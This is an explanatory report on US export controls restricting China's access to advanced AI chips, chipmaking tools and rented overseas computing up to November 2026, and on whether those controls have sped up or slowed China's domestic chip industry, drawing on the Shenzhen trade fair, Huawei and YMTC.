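# China's domestic chip industry under US export controls, to November 2026

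## How AI chips are made and what the United States restricts

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Since November 2026 it has also restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these export controls.

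China is building its own chip industry in response, though the project began before the controls. In 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Chinese government set the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. People disagree about whether the controls have sped up or slowed the project, and they could have done both in different parts of the industry.

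### The path of one chip

Several companies in different countries help make Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. Nvidia, in California, designs the chip and owns no factory. AMD, its closest American rival, works the same way. Both use electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what a circuit should do into a plan for billions of transistors and the wires between them. The leading EDA suppliers are two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA.

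Nvidia then sends the plan to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan, the leading foundry company, makes the H100. Samsung of South Korea is a distant second, and SMIC is the largest foundry in China. TSMC builds the circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film, another prints a pattern on it with light, and a third etches away the parts the pattern leaves exposed. An advanced chip needs dozens of these layers.

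A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named by a number of nanometres, such as 14, 7 or 5. A smaller number means denser and more efficient chips, although it no longer matches any physical length on the chip. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Roughly 60 chips as large as the H100 fit on one wafer, so a yield of 80 per cent leaves 48 to sell and a yield of 30 per cent leaves 18, for nearly the same cost. A foundry can therefore produce working chips on a node long before it can produce them cheaply or in quantity.

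In lithography, the printing step, China depends most heavily on a single foreign company. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the newest kind of machine, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and it has never sold one to China. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, calls the firm one of the key bottlenecks in making chips. The older kind of machine uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), whose longer wavelength prints coarser lines. A foundry with only DUV machines can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with shifted masks, a technique called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield. The leading makers of deposition, etching and inspection tools are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) and Japanese (Tokyo Electron).

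A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The last stage, packaging, joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base. TSMC also packages the H100, though some firms specialize in packaging. A company can partly compensate for a less advanced process node by packaging several chips into one larger product.

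Almost every advanced chip factory in the world uses American tools and software, and most of the controls depend on this for their force, although American firms do not run the most advanced foundries or make most of the memory.

### What self-reliance can mean

People who argue about Chinese self-reliance in chips often mean different things by it. One is market share, the portion of China's demand that Chinese firms meet. Another is independence, the ability to produce chips without foreign inputs such as ASML's machines or Korean memory. The third is parity with the world's best chips.

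Market share, independence from foreign suppliers and parity with Nvidia are separate measures. Every Ascend chip that Huawei sells in China raises Chinese firms' share of the market. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Huawei used other design firms as go-betweens to have Ascend chips made at TSMC, so sales of those chips are not evidence of independence. China could also become fully independent without reaching parity, if its chips were still several years behind Nvidia's.

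The controls may affect market share, independence and parity differently. A ban on a foreign chip almost automatically raises the Chinese market share, because once Nvidia is out, Chinese suppliers hold more of whatever market is left, even if their chips are no better than before. Independence and parity require new machines and processes. A ban on foreign tools makes these more urgent to develop, but also harder to do without in the meantime, so only evidence can show whether the ban helps or hurts.

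### The controls from 2019 to mid-2026

The first measures targeted particular companies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations to which nobody may sell US technology without a licence. A listing is not a complete ban, because BIS can grant licences. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it reportedly approved exports worth more than $100 billion to Huawei and SMIC, though that figure is the value of the licences, not of actual sales.

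The listing covered American goods, so TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed in its Taiwan plants. In 2020 BIS closed that route by extending its foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to foreign-made items produced with US technology, software or equipment. Any foundry using American tools then needed a licence to make chips for Huawei. BIS added SMIC to the list at the end of that year on milder terms, restricting technology for nodes below 10 nanometres but not for 14 nanometres and older.

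On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from restricting particular companies to restricting technologies. Its new rules covered sales to any buyer in China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later because Nvidia had designed chips that fell outside them. The 2022 rules tested a chip on both its computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia kept the computing power of its A100 and H100, cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

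The October 2023 rule dropped the link speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP), the BIS measure of a chip's computing power, and on a second measure that relates TPP to the chip's size. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second therefore gets no higher score for using the shorter numbers. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and the H800 was far above that. Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which makes it better suited to running models than to training them.

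Controls on chipmaking tools followed a similar course. The United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands so that their toolmakers would face comparable limits. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, including tools for DUV multi-patterning. It also wrote new foreign direct product rules to "impair the capability" of certain countries to make advanced chips, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

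US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to Census Bureau data cited by the Congressional Research Service. These figures give a rough idea of how the export controls affected American tool sales, but they leave out what American firms ship to China from other countries. As of September 2025, BIS had not listed parts of the Chinese industry, including ChangXin Memory Technologies, which was leading China's effort to make HBM and could still buy American equipment.

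The United States issued two AI chip rules in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that foundries and packaging firms must make on their customers, which are directly relevant to Huawei's use of go-betweens at TSMC. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. The second rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have sorted all countries into three tiers, with free access for the United States and 18 partners, caps for most of the world and near-total refusal for China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop this second rule, which was never enforced.

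In 2025 the United States tightened some controls and loosened others. BIS required a licence for the H20 in the spring and, in August, approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. It warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips would break US rules because, it said, Huawei had developed them in violation of the controls. It restricted EDA software in May and lifted the restriction in July. A rule extending the controls to affiliates of listed companies lasted only weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year. The suspension ends on 9 November 2026 unless it is extended.

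In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began case-by-case review of exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which has the H100's computing power and better memory, qualified, but Tao (2026) reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that shipments of that generation had halted by late November. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule had left it unclear whether this 2023 requirement still stood, according to the law-firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

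### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Under these controls, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent them. BIS had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore install Nvidia chips and sell time on them to customers in Shanghai.

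On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains two separate requirements, one on licences for five countries and one on data centres anywhere outside the United States. Press accounts disagree about where the rule applies. *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes only the licences for five countries, while others report the requirement for data centres.

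The data-centre rule requires a supplier to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, "wherever located", that will give significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is under such an embargo. An operator that bought chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones must also get a licence at that point. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule's severity will depend on how many licences BIS grants. Recommender systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

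Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them there, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent to those countries end up in China. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

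"Significant" has a number attached. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's reading of the new section 744.24, puts the threshold at 12 million aggregate TPP, and the Wiley alert gives the same figure. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre may supply Chinese companies with the computing power of about 760 H100s, or about 95 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, before it needs a licence. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same TPP as H100s, so that training run used nearly three times the threshold. The rule limits total computing power, so it permits fewer chips if they are newer and more powerful. Analysts also add up mixed stocks of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents,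 each equal to the computing power of one H100.

An operator cannot easily avoid the threshold by spreading customers over several sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities that share resources and balance their workloads as one. Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on both the threshold and the counting method before the 19 January 2027 deadline.

Under the BIS text, data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is not a general amnesty for earlier deployments. The same law firm points out that BIS also makes claims about their legal status, which the firm considers open to challenge. The rule's effect on Chinese AI companies depends on how much they were renting, for which there are only estimates.

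The rest of the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and narrows the ways in which a foundry can rebut the presumption that an advanced chip is a restricted one. Its origin is unusual too. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, of never having seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. (The "super intelligence" of the title is no new category of technology. A presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with it in official use.)

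### The declared aims and China's objection

American officials have justified the controls primarily on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". In its November 2026 rule, BIS added fears that AI trained on rented chips could lead to harms such as better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

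The controls also have a wider aim. The Congressional Research Service lists among their purposes keeping the American lead in chips and AI, slowing China's development of competitive capabilities, and countering its effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". The two aims are hard to separate because the same chips train commercial and military models, and because Chinese policy moves civilian technology into military use. But the wider aim matters to the argument over self-reliance, because if the controls were meant partly to slow China's chip industry and instead speed it up, they have failed at one of their purposes.

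The Chinese government rejects the security argument. On 17 November 2026 Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the new rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", Xinhua reported. By long-arm jurisdiction he meant that the United States was applying its own law to trade between other countries. The same day, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in normal business between Chinese and foreign companies, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The ministry said the rule departs from what the two countries' leaders had agreed. It asked for a return to consultation and promised countermeasures if the United States persists.

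China has carried out threats of this kind before. It has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. In July 2025, BIS withdrew its licence requirement for chip design (EDA) software after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets.

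## What NPR reported from a chip fair in Shenzhen

Some people in China's chip industry see the conflict with the United States as useful. The American public radio network NPR published interviews with a few of them on 19 December 2025. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls, China rallies its own chip industry* (Ruwitch, 2025) describes a trade fair in the southern city of Shenzhen that autumn, where visitors crowded around Chinese chipmaking equipment and talked about overtaking the Americans.

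The fair was the WESEMiBAY Semiconductor Ecosystem Expo, which ran from 15 to 17 October. It was the second of its kind, and Shenzhen Daily's *Semiconductor expo hits this week* (2025) put it at more than 600 companies on 60,000 square metres, up from 400 companies the year before. According to 张 (2025), in *湾芯展2025将于10月开幕* ("SEMiBAY 2025 to open in October"), the fair carries out a Shenzhen plan to give each industrial cluster its own exhibition. The city government and its planning commission guide the fair, and a local industry alliance hosts it. Foreign companies can exhibit too, and ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron all did in 2024, alongside the Chinese firms that hope to replace them.

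### The crowd at SiCarrier's booth

Ruwitch found a crowd taking pictures and filming livestreams at the booth of SiCarrier, which makes machines for chip factories, including tools that deposit very thin films on wafers. The company was four years old, and admirers already called it a key player on China's "national team", the state-backed companies trying to overcome Western restrictions. It made no executives available to NPR.

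The Shenzhen city government, which guided the fair, also owned SiCarrier, the exhibitor that drew the crowd. Pan, Zhu and colleagues of the news agency Reuters reported the ownership in May 2025. In TechNode's *Semicon China 2025* (2025), Stewart Randall, a consultant who helps Western technology firms expand in East Asia, identified the city's investment vehicle as the Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, which has also invested in two other companies with links to Huawei. Industry executives told Reuters that SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei unit that made chip tools, though Huawei said it had no affiliation with the company.

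SiCarrier had been more forthcoming in March 2025, when it introduced about 30 products at Semicon China, a larger fair in Shanghai. *China's new chip tool champion SiCarrier offers self-reliance hope amid US restrictions* (Chen, 2025) reported that the company promoted them as "100 per cent domestically controllable", meaning independent of foreign suppliers. Visitors to a booth can't check that claim, because they can't tell from the outside of a machine who made its pumps and valves.

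SiCarrier's main booth at the crowded Shenzhen fair had no new chipmaking equipment, Hsiao (2025) reported in *Subsidiary of China's SiCarrier launches home-grown EDA software at SEMiBAY 2025*. Observers had hoped for lithography tools. Two SiCarrier subsidiaries did launch new products. One introduced an oscilloscope, which measures fast electrical signals. The subsidiary's chief executive said its bandwidth was five times that of existing Chinese models, according to Caixin's *China Debuts Ultrafast Oscilloscope in Drive to Break Tech Barriers* (2025). The other introduced two EDA programs, which China Daily's *Cutting-edge chip technology on display at expo* (2025) shows are for drawing circuit diagrams and laying out circuit boards, not for planning the transistors inside a chip.

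### What people at the fair told Ruwitch

Zhang Hengming, who chairs an AI electronics alliance, was at SiCarrier's booth. He called the company's products excellent and said that technology friction with the United States was, overall, good for China's chip industry. He also said that "we support made-in-China products" so that they can get stronger. The friction might help by giving Chinese foundries more reason to buy Chinese tools. Toolmakers improve their machines by testing them with the foundries that use them, but a foundry that can freely buy American tools has little reason to put up with a beginner's. It has more reason if the American tools may stop coming or if it wants to be patriotic. Pan and colleagues found that a few Chinese foundries had bought SiCarrier equipment to show support for the government's venture. Others were reluctant because they feared that Huawei would learn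 their trade secrets through the machines.

Jarod Wang, who works for a chip design firm in Shenzhen, mostly listed obstacles in his speech at the fair. He said China cannot buy the best processors for AI data centres or the best machines for making its own, faces restrictions on cloud computing, and has to contend with leading AI software written for foreign chips. It is unclear which cloud restrictions Wang had in mind, since BIS did not restrict rented computing power until a year later. The software problem is the only one of these that export rules did not create. Programmers got used to Nvidia's chips when anyone could buy them, and a Chinese company that switches to Huawei's has to adapt its programs whether or not the controls stay.

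Wang was optimistic all the same. He told Ruwitch that Chinese companies would have to stop copying and find their own ways forward, but he saw no major technical barriers in chipmaking: "It simply requires time and resources."

A supporter of the controls could agree with nearly all of that. Denying China tools is meant to make chipmaking slower and more resource-intensive. The Chinese state has supplied upward of $200 billion, by NPR's figure, but it cannot make up for lost time as easily. Ruwitch noted that China can design and prototype relatively advanced chips but has not mastered mass production. A foundry's costs depend heavily on yield, so that is a large gap to describe as a matter of time. China Daily reported that another participant, Jin Xianmin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, praised China's progress across chip technology but made an exception for the shortage of lithography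 machines.

Zeng Yaoguang's company makes precision tools that run on compressed air, for chip plants and other factories. He said such tools were high technology in China fifteen years ago and are now very common, and he thought chips could become just as common in 30 or 50 years. He also thought China might surpass the United States in semiconductors very quickly, which is hard to reconcile with that timeline. If today's advanced chips become ordinary goods in China in 2055, that will not help a Chinese company that needs them to train a model in 2027, and the American officials who wrote the controls would welcome a delay that long.

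Ruwitch linked this confidence to a story the Communist Party regularly tells, in which China is an underdog that achieves breakthroughs through self-reliance, as it did with nuclear weapons and spaceflight. The people he met may well believe it, but it is also the safe thing to say to a foreign reporter at a government-sponsored fair.

### Two American experts on selling the H200

In December 2025, after the fair but before NPR's report, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to selected buyers in China. Administration officials argued that access to good American chips, though not the best, would keep China reliant on US technology and weaken its drive for independence.

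Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University and the author of *Chip War*, doubted this. He told Ruwitch that private companies in China might like to buy American chips, but the government was "dead set" on building its own chip industry and had been working on it for over a decade. His evidence was that in the previous six months the government had told Chinese technology companies not to buy certain US chips. If Miller is right, the officials' plan relies on companies that do not have the final say on whether they can buy the chips. Nearly a year later, in *How Jensen Huang's return as NVIDIA's CEO is going over in China*, Pak (2026) described Beijing as still weighing whether it wanted Nvidia's chips at all.

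Miller added that China does not trust American supply chains. This fits his view that the commitment is old, but the controls are an obvious reason for the distrust. China set its goal in 2014, before Huawei's listing in 2019, but the instructions to avoid American chips came in 2025. Without the controls, Beijing might still have wanted its own industry but been content to let its companies buy from Nvidia for another decade.

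The other expert was David Sacks, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations (not the David Sacks who advised the White House on AI). He thought the sale carried a strategic risk. He said that for someone who believes AI will change economies and perhaps warfare, it makes no sense to give a chief rival the tools it needs to win. His objection is about what China could do with the chips, so it would hold even if the sales slowed Huawei down. It assumes that Chinese AI developers are short of computing power and would get much further with more.

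### How far a trade fair can serve as evidence

Reporting of this kind is good evidence of mood and motive. People in the industry told Ruwitch that they take the American restrictions as a reason to buy Chinese and work harder. He also showed who is involved: a city-owned toolmaker, small suppliers, and an alliance whose chairman brings a flag. Production statistics would leave out most of this information.

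The fair offers a favorable sample of the industry, though, because it attracts companies with something to sell and people who are already enthusiastic. Engineers whose projects failed for lack of a foreign part have no reason to exhibit there.

SiCarrier's earlier appearances also show that crowds are a poor guide to quality. At the Shanghai fair in March 2025, Randall wrote, he had to fight to get near the front of a press conference that seemed to have drawn more than 1,000 people, and he thought he had never seen a busier booth at any expo. He still had many questions about how well the equipment performed. The company showed photographs instead of machines, according to All About Industries' *ASML is gradually getting competition in China* (2025), while an employee told a Chinese newspaper that every device on show had already reached mass production. But two of the people who spoke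 to Pan and colleagues said most of the line was still under development. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein thought it "nearly impossible" for such a young company to have developed such complex machines and put them through the long checks that customers require. Li (2025), in *China's SiCarrier returns to equipment expo with bold claims, but industry has doubts*, reported that SiCarrier brought images and scale models when it exhibited again that September in the city of Wuxi.

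TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Maker SiCarrier Reportedly Hits RMB65B Valuation, Secures Billion-Yuan Orders* (2025) relayed a Chinese press report that SiCarrier had orders above 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, with the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong among its customers. Orders are better evidence of quality than crowds at a fair, but they are still imperfect evidence when some foundries buy out of loyalty.

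The company with the busiest booth is not necessarily the one that matters most. Reuters (2026) reported in July that Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company in Shanghai, was leading production of China's first home-grown immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines than other DUV tools by shining the light through water. Aishengna had taken in teams from leading Chinese lithography start-ups, and about five machines were planned for that year. Anyone following the trade fairs would have been watching SiCarrier or the older toolmaker SMEE instead. City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026) reported that SMEE staff announced in Shanghai in March 2026 that the company's lithography systems had entered mass production.

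The fair is even weaker evidence about cause. Showing that the controls sped the industry up requires an estimate of how it would have developed without them, which nobody at the fair could have observed. SiCarrier was founded in 2021, after the first controls, which is consistent with the controls having led to its creation, but about as consistent with the government already wanting domestic toolmakers. Ruwitch (2023) had also raised the idea of acceleration two years before the Shenzhen report, in *U.S. restrictions on tech investment in China bolster China's policy of self-reliance*, so the interviews are better read as illustrations of the idea than as a test of it.

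### The three positions in the report

Zhang comes closest to saying outright that the controls speed up China's progress. On this view, the controls gave Chinese suppliers customers they would not otherwise have had, and gave the government a stronger reason to fund the effort.

A second position is that China was committed anyway and the controls hold it back. Nobody in Ruwitch's report puts it quite that way, but Miller describes the commitment, and Wang's list of things that China cannot buy is much of the evidence that the controls hold it back. Someone could hold this position and also believe that the controls speed China up, if the two effects come in different periods. A guest on NPR (2026), in a broadcast from China that May, said that the sanctions had worked, in that China was behind in AI, but that in 10 to 30 years they might turn out to have forced Chinese companies to create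 credible alternatives to American products. The host, Steve Inskeep, pointed out that those companies had not built the alternative yet.

The officials who defended the H200 sales argue that selling China good chips would weaken its drive to make its own. They share Zhang's premise that Chinese firms build more when they cannot buy. But if Miller is right that the Chinese government will pursue its own industry whatever Nvidia offers, China could buy the H200s and keep building its own chips.

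## The case that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

In June 2026 Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, made much the same point as Zhang had at the Shenzhen fair. When asked how Huawei came up with its new LogicFolding chip design, Xu said the company would not have done it unless the United States had forced it to, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*. In the translation given by TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government*, he thanked the Americans for "enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow".

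Xu has an interest in telling this story, because Huawei sells the chips that Chinese companies buy when they can't get Nvidia's and would like Washington to conclude that sanctions are useless. But he also admitted that Huawei is some years behind in making chips. In 2018 it was one of only two companies selling phones with 7-nanometre processors, which TSMC made for it. After BIS cut it off from TSMC, its revenue fell by 28.5 per cent in a year. It sold 240 million phones in 2019 and hoped to sell 30 million in 2023, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The growth that Xu is grateful for took place largely among Huawei's Chinese suppliers, while Huawei bore much of the loss.

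### A larger share or a stronger industry

People who say the controls have backfired may be making the weak claim that Chinese suppliers gain a larger share of the Chinese market, even if China as a whole has fewer or worse chips. Or they may be making the strong claim that China ends up with more capability than it would have had without the controls.

Nvidia had about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, according to an estimate cited in the same CSIS paper. Suppose that China was getting 100 units of computing power a year, 95 from Nvidia and 5 from domestic chipmakers, and that a complete ban led those chipmakers to produce 25. Their market share would rise from 5 to 100 per cent and their output would grow fivefold, but China would get only a quarter as much computing power a year as before. That would make the weak claim true. For the strong claim to be true, Chinese output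 would have to keep growing until it passed what China would have had with Nvidia still selling there, and Nvidia's sales would presumably have grown in the meantime.

### How losing foreign suppliers could help Chinese ones

The argument starts with Chinese customers' preference for foreign products. For decades the government pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly resisted because foreign chips were better, according to Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell in the 2026 CSIS study *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Chip factories were just as choosy about tools. A factory has about 1,200 machines, and a bad one can ruin wafers that the others processed correctly, so a cheaper Chinese machine could prove very expensive. In another CSIS report, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export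 Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024) found that the leading Chinese chipmakers had frequently ignored the policy of buying local and sought the most advanced tools available, which were often American.

The controls took away some of these options and made others risky. In April 2018 the United States restricted sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and other Chinese companies saw that the same could happen to them. A factory that can legally buy an American etching machine still has to consider whether it will be able to get spare parts in five years. The threat of new rules can therefore help Chinese toolmakers sell their machines even when factories can still legally buy foreign ones.

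Chinese toolmakers then won 47 per cent of machinery tenders from Chinese foundries in the first eight months of 2023, according to a brokerage analysis that Reinsch and colleagues cite. That year, revenue rose about 50 per cent at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, and 32 per cent at AMEC, which is best known for etching machines.

The orders also brought engineering feedback from working factories, which toolmakers need to improve their machines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the controls to push Chinese factories to develop more tools jointly with local suppliers, who will probably spend some of the new revenue on research into more advanced machines. Tom's Hardware describes the same process for AI chips, where Chinese designers sell to customers who can't get Nvidia's products and put the earnings into better designs. Reinsch and colleagues report that the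 state's money and customers' new preference for Chinese suppliers also attracted private investors.

By this stage, private companies share the state's long-standing goal of self-reliance. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the controls helped to align Chinese organisations that had been less committed to reducing their reliance on American technology. The most detailed statement of this case is American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). In it, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, quotes people in the Chinese industry who told him, "your (U.S.) technology controls are helping China achieve its industrial policy goals".

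The mechanism is plausible, but the orders are only partial evidence for it. Some companies told Reinsch and colleagues that officials require Chinese chipmakers to buy most of their equipment from an approved list of domestic suppliers, even where this hurts yields. It's hard to tell how many of the orders government pressure alone would have produced. The controls also still let Chinese chipmakers buy many foreign tools. In the first quarter of 2024 Chinese buyers provided 45 per cent of the major Western toolmakers' revenue, nearly twice the share of a year earlier, partly because they were stockpiling machines in case of further restrictions.

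Estimates of local firms' share of the Chinese tool market differ widely. Reinsch and colleagues give 21 per cent for 2022 and 40 per cent for 2023. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from late 2024, puts the 2023 share at 9.6 per cent by dollar value and mentions an outside estimate of 15 per cent. The CSIS localization study has the share rising from between 10 and 15 per cent before the controls to 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. Combining the Reinsch figure for 2023 with the localization study's figure for 2025 would make the share appear to fall. The localization study's own series shows a large rise, but it cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of state support.

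### How YMTC replaced its American tools

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and solid-state drives. Because of what happened to YMTC in 2023, CSIS called it the clearest test of what American controls can do to a Chinese chipmaker without help from allies. Manufacturers fit more data on a NAND chip by stacking more layers of memory cells. That takes very good machines for depositing films and etching deep, narrow holes through them, and Chinese toolmakers are much stronger in those areas than in lithography.

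YMTC started removing American suppliers in 2019, and more than 800 people worked on it full-time for two years. YMTC also looked into which foreign firms supplied parts to the American toolmakers, so that it could buy from them directly. The work continued while Wuhan was under quarantine in early 2020, and trains still brought employees to the plant, according to KrASIA's *US-China tech war*. After the city reopened, hundreds of engineers, many from little-known Chinese toolmakers, worked at the site in three shifts a day.

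No significant American controls applied to YMTC when it began its campaign. CSIS, in its paper on the true impact of the controls, attributes the campaign to fear of future controls. This supports the idea that the threat of controls can be enough to change what a company buys. But YMTC had more than three years to prepare, which makes it a slightly favorable example.

In October 2022 BIS restricted American equipment and staff for factories making NAND with 128 or more layers. Triolo wrote in an earlier essay for American Affairs that American toolmakers had to pull their American staff out of YMTC's plant. That December BIS put YMTC on the Entity List with a presumption that it would refuse any licence. The controls at first had their intended effect, and YMTC abandoned plans for a 232-layer product, at least temporarily.

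YMTC recovered by getting tools wherever it could. CSIS reported in 2023 that the company had government subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, American machines it had already bought, and Chinese machines that were improving. A YMTC investor later told the Financial Times that the company uses a Chinese machine if there is a usable one, otherwise tries countries other than the United States, and if that fails, develops the machine with a supplier.

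TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that Chinese suppliers, including AMEC, Naura and the deposition specialist Piotech, had taken over major steps in YMTC's production. YMTC still relied on ASML and the American firm Lam Research for key tools. Its latest chips made with Chinese equipment had more defects and lower yields, so YMTC was in effect bearing losses while its suppliers learned.

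The suppliers do seem to have learned. TrendForce reported that Piotech's share of one type of deposition machine on YMTC's production lines rose from 15 to 30 per cent. Triolo argues in American Affairs that before the controls, YMTC would have bought from leading American and Japanese firms and played them off against each other. Having to rely on AMEC and Naura instead gave those two production experience they would not otherwise have gained so quickly, and let them move from copying foreign machines to improving their own.

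YMTC built its first two factories largely with Western equipment. For the third, it bought more than half of the equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs*. That is a big change, but smaller than Triolo suggested in February, when he wrote that the factory would reportedly be entirely domestic. YMTC still imports its lithography machines, and the Chinese alternatives are years from supporting volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50 percent domestic tooling threshold*. Digitimes reported in April 2026 that the third factory would open later in the year and reach 50,000 wafers a month in 2027.

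YMTC is doing well commercially, helped by a worldwide shortage of NAND. It had 14 per cent of world NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, behind Samsung and SK Hynix but ahead of Micron, according to figures in China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026).

YMTC's history is good evidence for the strong claim as it applies to the toolmakers. It's hard to see why YMTC would have relied on AMEC and Piotech for so much of its production so soon without the controls. The history is much weaker evidence that the controls left YMTC itself better off. YMTC was already planning a 232-layer product when the United States cut it off, and with American machines it might have reached third place earlier and wasted fewer wafers.

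### How far the holders go

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research institute, argues that if the controls speed up a self-sustaining Chinese technology industry, the long-term result will likely be "a stronger competitor, not a weaker one" (Castro 2026, *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*). He grants that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to accept less capable technology. His main reason for expecting a stronger competitor is that nobody can build a billion-dollar business on chips that may become unavailable the next time the rules change. Customers who leave Nvidia for this reason help pay for its rivals, and programmers who learn to write for Chinese chips add to the software that runs on them.

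His institute, ITIF, had already made a stronger claim in *Backfire* (2025), which says that Huawei is "a more innovative company today" than before the United States tried to choke its supply chain. Even if that is true, the controls may not be the reason. Huawei has had years to improve, so the relevant comparison is with how innovative it would be today if it had kept its access to TSMC.

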